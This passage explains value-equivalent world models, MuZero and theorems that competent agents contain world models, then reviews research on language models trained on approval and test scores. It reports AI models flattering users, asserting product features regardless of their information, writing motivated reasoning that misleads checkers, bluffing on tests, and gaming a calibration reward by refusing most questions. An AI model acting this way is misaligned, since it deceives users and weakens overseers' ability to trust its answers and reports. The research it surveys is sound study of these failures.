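Here A is the action that π chooses, r is the immediate reward, S′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E means the average over what might happen. A second model, with its own rewards and probabilities, gives its own updates, written T̃_π v. The two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if and only if

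T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in V

Suppose an animal stands in a hall with two doors. Each leads to one of four rooms, which may be red or blue and may or may not contain food. The true probabilities are:

| Door | Red, food | Blue, food | Red, empty | Blue, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Right | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |

The left door leads to food 80% of the time and the right door 40%. Now take a model that keeps only those two figures and treats the colour of the walls as a coin toss. If a room with food is worth 10, an empty one is worth 0 and γ is 0.9, both models give:

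Left: 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2  
Right: 0.9 × 0.4 × 10 = 3.6

The food-only model is perfect for eating. But if the animal wants a red room instead, and red rooms are worth 10, the true values are 2.7 for the left door and 8.1 for the right. The food-only model gives 4.5 for both, so it can't help the animal choose between them.

This view keeps usefulness separate from truth, so it is not a pragmatist theory of truth. The food-only model is as useful as the true one for an animal that only eats, but the even odds it assigns to colour are still wrong. A model with no states for colour couldn't be wrong about colour, because it wouldn't represent colour at all. Likewise, MuZero's model couldn't be wrong about the cloud if its hidden state leaves the cloud out.

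### Why more goals leave fewer models

The true model is value equivalent to itself for any sets of policies and functions, so an agent that can represent it never has to abandon it in order to plan well. Usually, though, many false models would work just as well, and adding policies or functions to the sets rules some of them out.

For the left door, a model needs four probabilities that add up to 1, so three of them are free to vary. To get the value of food right, the two rooms with food must have a total probability of 0.8. To get the value of red rooms right, the red rooms must have a total of 0.3. That leaves one number free, so a model with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5, 0 and 0.2, in the order of the table, would pass both tests. If the animal comes to want food *in* a red room, this model fails, because it puts the chance at 0.3 when it is really 0.1. This third test fixes the last free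 number, so only the true probabilities pass all three.

A new goal doesn't always rule out more models. If food becomes twice as valuable, every model that passed before will still pass. Grimm and colleagues prove that a new function rules out more models only if it isn't a weighted sum of the old ones. The policies matter too, because a model tested only on an animal that always goes left could have any probabilities for the right door and still pass. With enough different policies and functions, only the true model passes.

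A small brain or program may be unable to hold the true model, so it matters what its model records. Suppose the model can record only one fact about each room. A model trained to describe the rooms as accurately as possible might record the colour, if that is easier to predict, while one trained for value equivalence would record the food. Grimm and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on several simple tasks, including catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. Training for value equivalence led to better behaviour, especially when the models were small.

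A later paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), repeats that such models can ignore what is irrelevant to the task. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of systems that act in the physical world, notes a drawback. An internal state good enough for ranking one policy's actions may not work for another objective or for estimating forces.

### What MuZero's model gets wrong

Training a model for value equivalence doesn't guarantee that it will achieve it. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 80 MuZero programs on three tasks, which were balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards the models predicted with the actual rewards for the same actions.

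When the programs acted as they normally did, the models' predictions a step or two ahead were almost perfect, but the errors grew for predictions further ahead. The errors were also larger for sequences of actions that the program was unlikely to choose. In the first two tasks, a model from early in training was bad at evaluating the better policy that the same program would have later. This matters because a planner can discover a better policy only if its model rates that policy as better.

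He and colleagues also let the search try all moves equally, without the policy to guide it. They used only the model to predict what would follow, so that the learned value estimates couldn't make up for its errors. This search worked when it used the real rules of each task. With MuZero's model, it worked to some extent for the pole and failed completely for the spacecraft and Breakout. Results improved when the policy guided the search again, partly because it kept the search to actions whose outcomes the model could predict.

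So MuZero's model is useful mainly for judging behaviour close to what the program already does. This is a worse fault than leaving out the cloud, because reward is the one thing the model is supposed to get right. Similarly, the hopeful patient's belief helped until the patient had to make a new kind of decision, about the lease.

He and colleagues tested small tasks and one training method, and suggest that other methods may generalise better. EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero described in *Reinforcement Learning*, also trains the model to predict its own next hidden state. This gives the model more to learn from than rewards, values and moves, though it still doesn't have to reconstruct the screen.

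### Whether a capable agent must have a model of the world

An animal with enough different goals would need the true probabilities for the two doors if it planned with a model. But perhaps it could manage without a model by learning a good response to each situation. The good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, doesn't rule this out. It is supposed to show that whatever controls a system well must be a model of it, but it proves something much weaker, since even a device that always did the same thing could count as a "model" in its sense. Two recent results are more informative.

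*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that must keep making good decisions when its surroundings change. Its example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. Suppose she can mark patients as urgent, which gains 6 if the patient is ill and loses 2 if not. By the smoke alarm rule, she should mark a patient when the chance of illness is above 2/(2 + 6), or 25%. She can't examine anyone, but she knows that the earlier treatment cured a share q of those who were ill. If a share p were ill to begin with, the chance that a patient is still ill is p(1 − q).

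If she always decides correctly and marks patients as urgent until q reaches 50%, then p × 0.5 = 0.25, so p must be 50%. Somebody who knew what her decisions were worth could work out from them how common the illness had been, without ever having seen a patient. So her way of deciding must contain this information, whether or not she could state it.

Richens and Everitt use such switching points to recover much more. For almost every decision problem they consider, the best decisions under all the shifts reveal every variable that affects how well the agent does, including those it can't observe, and which of these variables cause which others. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best ones, the recovered model is approximate and may miss weak causes.

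The theorem's assumptions are strong. The agent must cope with interventions on every variable and know which have occurred, and its decision must not change the surroundings that determine how good the decision was. Richens and Everitt expect that the last assumption can be removed, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan with extending the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do change those surroundings. The theorem also covers only causes of what the agent cares about. If wall colour had no effect on food, an agent that wanted only food would not need to know anything about colour.

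### Many goals in one world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the surroundings fixed and vary the goals. They assume a world with a finite number of states, in which the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other, and in which the probabilities never change. A goal is a series of up to n steps for the agent to complete, or a choice between such series. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Their result is that anyone with access to the agent's policy can then estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error no greater than

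√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the agent must go through the left door 100 times, and its first action commits it either to finding a red room at most k times or to finding one more than k times. Since 30% of the rooms behind that door are red, a competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is 10 and "at most k" when k is 50. It will switch somewhere near 30, which reveals the approximate probability that the left door leads to a red room.

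For an agent with δ = 0.2 and a transition that happens half the time, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.06 for goals of 201. For a transition that happens 1% of the time, the limit at 51 steps is about 0.02, which is twice the transition's probability. An agent may therefore be competent by this standard and still be badly wrong about rare events, which can matter most, as fires do for a smoke alarm.

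Goals that take only one step don't require a model. If an agent goes left for food, that shows left is the better choice, but not whether the chances of finding food are 80% on the left and 40% on the right, or 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that even an agent that always makes the best choice for one-step goals reveals nothing useful about these probabilities.

Another test of the method used programs in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every program failed completely at some goals, so none met the assumptions. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average, and they improved as the programs learned to handle longer goals.

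This agent needs less causal knowledge than the doctor. Suppose red rooms often contain food. Either someone puts food in rooms because they are red, or someone paints rooms red because they contain food. An agent that only moves from room to room can reach any goal without knowing which. But if someone repaints the rooms, the agent has to know whether the newly red ones will get food.

### Replies from 2026

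One reply, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), points out that the bets in the proof test whether an agent can tell which of two outcomes is more likely, not whether it can move about intelligently. This makes the theorem less surprising, because an agent that wins bets about probabilities must in some sense have information about them. The theorem still isn't trivial, because it doesn't assume that the agent can *state* a probability, and an agent that could achieve any goal would have to win these bets too.

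The same paper extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, though the estimates are worse because such an agent can hedge between the two bets. It also extends the theorem, within limits, to agents that can't see everything. If every state looked the same to an agent, its best policy wouldn't depend on the probabilities, so nobody could recover them from the policy.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires an agent to do well only on average, not at every goal. Suppose one side of a bet wins 80% of the time and the other 20%. An agent that picks the worse side one time in five wins 68% of the time, which is 15% below the best possible rate. So an agent that falls no more than 15% short of the best rate can't be picking the worse side more than one time in five. Nayebi uses limits of this kind to recover an approximate model, and to argue that an agent with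 an incomplete view must have a memory that separates histories with different likely outcomes. He adds that no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

All this depends on the agent being competent. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent falls far enough short on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour looks competent. Plantinga's story about Paul and the tiger similarly adjusts Paul's beliefs and desires until they fit what he does. So someone who watches a bad planner and assumes it is a good one could attribute the wrong model to it.

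Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems show only that a competent agent's policy contains information about the world, not that the agent uses it to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for anything from a video generator to a learned simulator, and that even a policy can be seen as containing one. MuZero has a model in a stronger sense, because its search runs the model forward to choose a move. On a teleosemantic theory, an agent that merely contained the information might not represent the world. Othello-GPT did more than contain information about the board, since editing that information changed the moves it predicted.

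The theorems still show that an agent with one goal can do well with a model that gets most things wrong, but an agent that can reach any goal in its world must have accurate information about how that world works. The forager simulations showed a similar pattern for perception. MuZero has only one goal in each game, so the 2025 theorem doesn't apply to it.

### States that depend on the goal

The theorems and the definition of value equivalence both start from a list of the world's states, such as the four rooms. An animal has to sort its experiences into states itself, and its goals may affect how it does so. *States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2023) defines a goal as a preference among sequences of experience, and assigns two sequences to the same state if they serve the goal equally well. A hungry rat, for example, would be in the same state whether it found cheese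 in a red room or a blue one. If the rat were instead looking for somewhere dark to hide, its state would depend on how light the room was, regardless of the cheese.

Amir, Niv and Langdon derive states from a goal, whereas most accounts begin with states and define a goal as reaching some of them. In *Learning telic-controllable state representations*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2024) ask how finely to divide experience. Finer states allow for more goals, but each goal may require a more complicated policy, so a limited agent benefits from what they call "deliberate ignorance" of some features.

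These papers offer a theoretical framework, and showing that an agent could form its states this way doesn't show that animals do. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) cites a 2022 study by Song, Niv, Langdon and others in which rats chose between responses after smelling different odours. The rats carried over little of what they learned from one kind of trial to another. This is a reason for caution, because if they had grouped trials purely by what they meant for reward, one would expect a lesson from one trial to help with others that had the same meaning for reward.

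There is also a limit on how much a goal can determine. When the rat stops being hungry and looks for a place to hide, it has to regroup the rooms by how dark they are. Darkness made no difference while the rat was eating, and unless it remembers which rooms were dark, it will have to go and look again.

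## Language models trained on approval and test scores

MuZero's model of a game only has to help it choose moves, but language models make statements to people, who may reward those statements for reasons other than truth. Language models are trained with three main kinds of reward, each of which favours true answers only under certain conditions. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting text. Approval training (reinforcement learning from human feedback) rewards it for answers that people like. Task training rewards it for solving problems with checkable answers, such as sums.

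### Predicting text and inventing birthdays

Pre-training favours true statements only to the extent that people write them, as the example of Australia's capital showed. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models would make errors even if all their training text were true.

One of their examples is birthdays. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can get one right only by luck or because it was in the training texts. Suppose 20% of the birthdays in those texts appear just once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of the birthdays in any further text would then be new to the model. But a model that predicts text well has to produce sentences like "Her birthday is 4 June" about as often as people write them, and it will nearly always get the date wrong for a person whose birthday wasn't in the training texts. Kalai and colleagues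 therefore expect a newly pre-trained model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays.

Engineers call plausible falsehoods like these "hallucinations." A model that always answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would be very bad at predicting text. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

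### Why guessing pays in tests

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this. They give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected scores are:

Answering: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6  
Saying "I don't know": 0

However low the chance of being right, guessing never loses. Now suppose that a wrong answer costs 3 points:

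Answering: 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6  
Saying "I don't know": 0

The model should now admit that it doesn't know. Answering breaks even at 75% confidence and raises the expected score only above that. In general, examiners who want answers only above a confidence of t should deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, apparently by mistake, since its formula gives 3. This is the same calculation we used to find how sure a person should be before believing something, given how much she minds errors.

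Two hypothetical models each know the answers to 70 questions out of 100. On the other 30, one says "I don't know" and the other guesses, getting 6 right. The usual marking gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so the guesser wins by 76 to 70, despite making 24 false statements. If each wrong answer lost 3 points, the guesser would score 4 and the other model would still score 70.

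Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine mark answers simply as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". They suggest stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, because how cautious a model should be depends on that penalty. Their case rests on an argument about incentives, and they don't report an experiment in which new marking reduced hallucinations. But developers compete on these scores, so the incentives probably have some effect.

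Marking of this kind still rewards accurate estimates, because the guesser scores best by picking the answer most likely to be true. But it gains nothing by revealing how uncertain its estimates are. Like McKay and Efferson's George Clooney, it can combine accurate estimates with a bold policy.

### Pleasing the user

Approval is a less reliable guide to truth, because people can like a false answer. A model is sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) reports that in 2023 Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. They also studied records of which answers people had preferred, and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's beliefs, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius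 Loops?* (2026).

Approval training can increase sycophancy even if raters usually prefer the truth. Suppose a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a model writes 100 replies, of which 20 agree and 80 correct the mistake. Raters give top marks to 10 of the replies that agree and 20 of the corrections. Most of the top-rated replies are true, but 33% of them agree with the user, compared with 20% of all the replies. Training the model to write more replies like the top-rated ones will therefore make it agree more often. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves more generally that sycophancy grows when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the model's highly rated ones.

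Something similar seems to have happened to ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing an update to its model GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* called the update "overly flattering or agreeable". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model fuelled users' anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had started to use people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

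Approval also misled OpenAI when it tested the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI relied on the users' reaction. It had no test specifically for sycophancy, and has since said it will add one. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's admission that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". People click the thumbs-up before they find out whether the advice was good, so the clicks can't measure what James meant by expedient "in the long run and on the whole".

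### Claims that no longer follow the facts

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured what approval training did to two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. They took the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that is indifferent to truth. In their test, a model acted as a shopping assistant to somebody who wanted a product with a certain feature. The assistant's information about the cheapest product said that it had the feature, said that it lacked it, or left the matter open. Across 3,600 scenarios, they recorded how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature. The results for Llama-3-8b were:

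| The assistant's information | Claimed the feature before approval training | Claimed it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

More than 80% of the trained model's replies got the top rating for user satisfaction. But the replies had become more misleading in ways that a check for false statements would miss. The assistant sometimes misled shoppers by mentioning only the truths that favoured a product, and after training this harmed their choices nearly twice as much.

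One explanation would be that training had confused the model about the products. To test this, Liang and colleagues also put the question to the model in multiple-choice form and used the probability it gave to each option as an estimate of its "internal belief". These estimates changed less than its claims did. They then calculated an index of indifference to truth:

index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the estimates and the claims. The index is 0 for a model that always asserts what it estimates to be true, even if its estimates are wrong. It is also 0 for a model that consistently lies, because its claims still depend on its estimates. An index near 1 means that the claims are almost unrelated to the estimates. Approval training raised the index by about 0.29.

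This is good evidence that a model's claims can become less truthful without its estimates becoming equally bad. But a multiple-choice answer is also an output, so this doesn't quite compare the model's internal representations with its output. The models were also small and dated from 2023 and 2024, and their training rewarded immediate satisfaction. The percentages show what such training can do, but they can't be used to estimate how often chatbots in 2026 mislead people.

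### Reasoning towards a rewarded answer

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that rewarding models for their answers can distort this reasoning too. They trained copies of another small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, to prefer a certain kind of answer. One copy learned to recommend a small payoff now over a larger one later. The reward depended on the answer and its format, not on the quality of the reasoning.

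They then gave each copy a set of principles that favoured the opposite answer. As training went on, the copies followed the principles less and reinterpreted them more. One copy was told to seek the greatest long-term benefit, but it chose the immediate payoff and argued that in a year it might not need the later one. Two other copies, one that had learned to prefer safe options and one that had learned to prefer risky ones, each found reasons for its own preference, so the reasoning seems to have followed the training rather than the merits of the options.

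Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, and distinguish it from reasoning that misreports how the model reached its answer. Clifford's shipowner could have honestly reported every thought that led him to trust his ship, and his reasoning would still have been biased. A model's biased reasoning can also mislead whoever checks its work. A small model correctly rejected some answers when it saw them alone, but accepted them after reading the reasoning.

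A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated how motivated the reasoning was from 1 to 5. One of the researchers also rated 50 samples, and 46 of those ratings were within a point of the model's. However, the main experiments asked most of the copies to state their preferred answer before considering the principles, which could lead them to justify that answer. When Howe and Carroll told the copies to follow the principles directly, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less smoothly. They ran each experiment only once.

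### Why accurate estimates can still be useful

Models trained on approval and test scores may still have accurate information. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that the goal a model is trained on doesn't determine how the model achieves it. Natural selection favoured humans for leaving descendants, yet humans track the truth about some things because this helps them survive and reproduce. A model might similarly track the truth because this helps it to predict text or pass tests. Even a model that deceives people will usually do it better with accurate information.

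As with MuZero, this applies only to what affects the reward. A shopping assistant that earned approval by saying every product had every feature would have no use for information about which features each product actually had, unless customers returned the products and gave the assistant lower ratings.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why predicting text might lead a model to separate true statements from false ones. False statements tend to occur together. Somebody who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to write that the Earth is flat. In a collection of news articles, about 2.1% of the events that annotators were certain about had not happened. If these false events had been scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false about 0.044% of the time.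 In fact, both were false 0.09% of the time, about twice as often. A model that detects one falsehood can therefore better predict what comes next.

Researchers trained very small models on texts that each made two claims, such as what the capital of France is and what nationality Churchill was. In each text, the claims were either both true or both chosen at random. The models first memorised the facts. Later they developed internal states that separated true statements from false ones, and used these to adjust how confidently they predicted the second claim. In theory, knowing whether a text is reliable saves up to 1 bit of information per prediction if half the texts are true, but only about 0.08 bits if 99% are.

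In this experiment, "true" meant whatever the training texts most often said about a subject. The same process would class a misconception as true if most writers shared it. The experiment therefore explains how predicting text could produce an internal signal of what reliable-looking texts say. That signal is a good guide to truth only where those texts are right.

### Four conditions for a belief

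An inner state must do more than differ between true and false statements to count as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein set aside whether such states have any content and propose four conditions for belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. Researchers test for them mainly with probes, like the one that read the board from Othello-GPT's activations.

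A state is accurate if it is mostly right about matters on which the model ought to have true beliefs, such as whether Paris is in France. Accuracy is required because true beliefs should help to explain the model's success. But a probe can be accurate on a set of test statements without having found a sign of truth, because the true statements may have something else in common, such as being easy to check online. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that did well on simple statements. When Herrmann and Levinstein added statements containing "not", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

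A coherent state should treat related statements consistently. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change the result. Burns and colleagues used this requirement to look for a sign of truth without telling the probe which statements were true. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) cites their work as showing that models represent the facts even when they answer wrongly. Herrmann and Levinstein are less convinced, because a state that tracked some other property, such as what most Westerners believe, would pass the same test. They had also found the method unreliable on sentences containing negations.

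Some of the trouble with "not" may come from which layers researchers probe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple positive statements at different layers of a model. Probes from layers 4 to 10 labelled nearly all true negated statements false and nearly all false ones true. This would make sense if the early layers encoded only the association between words such as "Paris" and "France". Probes from the middle layers generalised well, so the early failures don't show that models lack a coherent representation of truth.

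The third condition, uniformity, requires the same state to work for different subjects. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel et al., 2026) tested this on Llama-3.3-70B with statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe's score was the probability that it would rank a random true statement above a random false one, so random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe would score 1. Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on and also worked well on the other four.

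Probes trained on other kinds of truth did badly at detecting sycophancy. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again after adding a message from a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a sycophantic lie. The probes scored 0.74 on these lies before the model was trained as a chatbot, and only 0.62 afterwards. A probe trained on every kind of example at once did well on all of them, so the model did contain a general signal separating its honest answers from the others.

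Some of these answers may not have been lies. If someone with a doctorate in mathematics tells you that the answer is A, you may reasonably change your mind. The model's estimate might have changed along with its answer, and then a probe for truth should find no mismatch between them. The test shows that the model changed what it said under social pressure, but not that it still represented its first answer as true.

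Finally, the model has to use the state in deciding what to write. Researchers can check this by editing the state, as they did with Othello-GPT. When Ying and colleagues edited states specific to one kind of truth, the model became more confident in correct answers. When they edited the general state, its performance got slightly worse. So the general state, which best meets the condition of uniformity, seems to do badly on use. Llama may have several narrow states that are something like beliefs about particular subjects, rather than one state that marks whatever it takes to be true.

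### Rewarding honest confidence

If current rewards encourage bluffing, developers can change them, most simply by adding a fixed penalty for wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two earlier methods that do this. TruthRL deducts as much for a wrong answer as it gives for a right one, so answering raises the expected reward when the model is more than 50% confident. Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each size of penalty.

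Another approach is to have the model state its confidence and reward it for being calibrated. A model is calibrated if, for example, it is right 60% of the time when it says that it is 60% sure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a reward that Damani and colleagues designed for this purpose. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

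reward = c − (q − c)²

For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected rewards are:

Saying 100%: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2  
Saying 60%: 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × (−0.36) = 0.36

The honest figure gives the highest average score, whatever the chance of being right. If that chance is p, that average is p², so the model can also raise its score by finding better answers. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches the same formula, after some rescaling, by averaging over penalties for every confidence threshold from 0 to 1.

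The form of the penalty matters. Suppose developers replaced the square with a logarithm, adding ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. A model that honestly stated 60% confidence would then earn about −0.07 on average. It could earn 0 by giving an answer that was certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

Rewards for calibration can fail badly in practice. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares several such rewards. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

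| Reward scheme | Right answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Brier Score | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Brier-2 | 62.8% | 12.4% |
| Brier-1 | 66.5% | 7.0% |
| Brier-log Hybrid | 68.2% | 9.4% |

The first scheme produced nearly perfect calibration but almost no right answers. Under it, the small model Qwen 3 4B declined to answer about 94% of the questions, including 93% of the easy ones. It had apparently learned to avoid overconfidence by not answering. With the Brier-2 scheme, it declined 3% of the easy questions and 53% of the hard ones, which is much closer to what a user would want.

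*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* reports that its method largely preserves a model's other abilities and calibrates the model about as well as competing methods do. Like those methods, it needs an answer key. When someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a job, there is no answer key, and the easiest thing to measure is still whether the person liked the reply.
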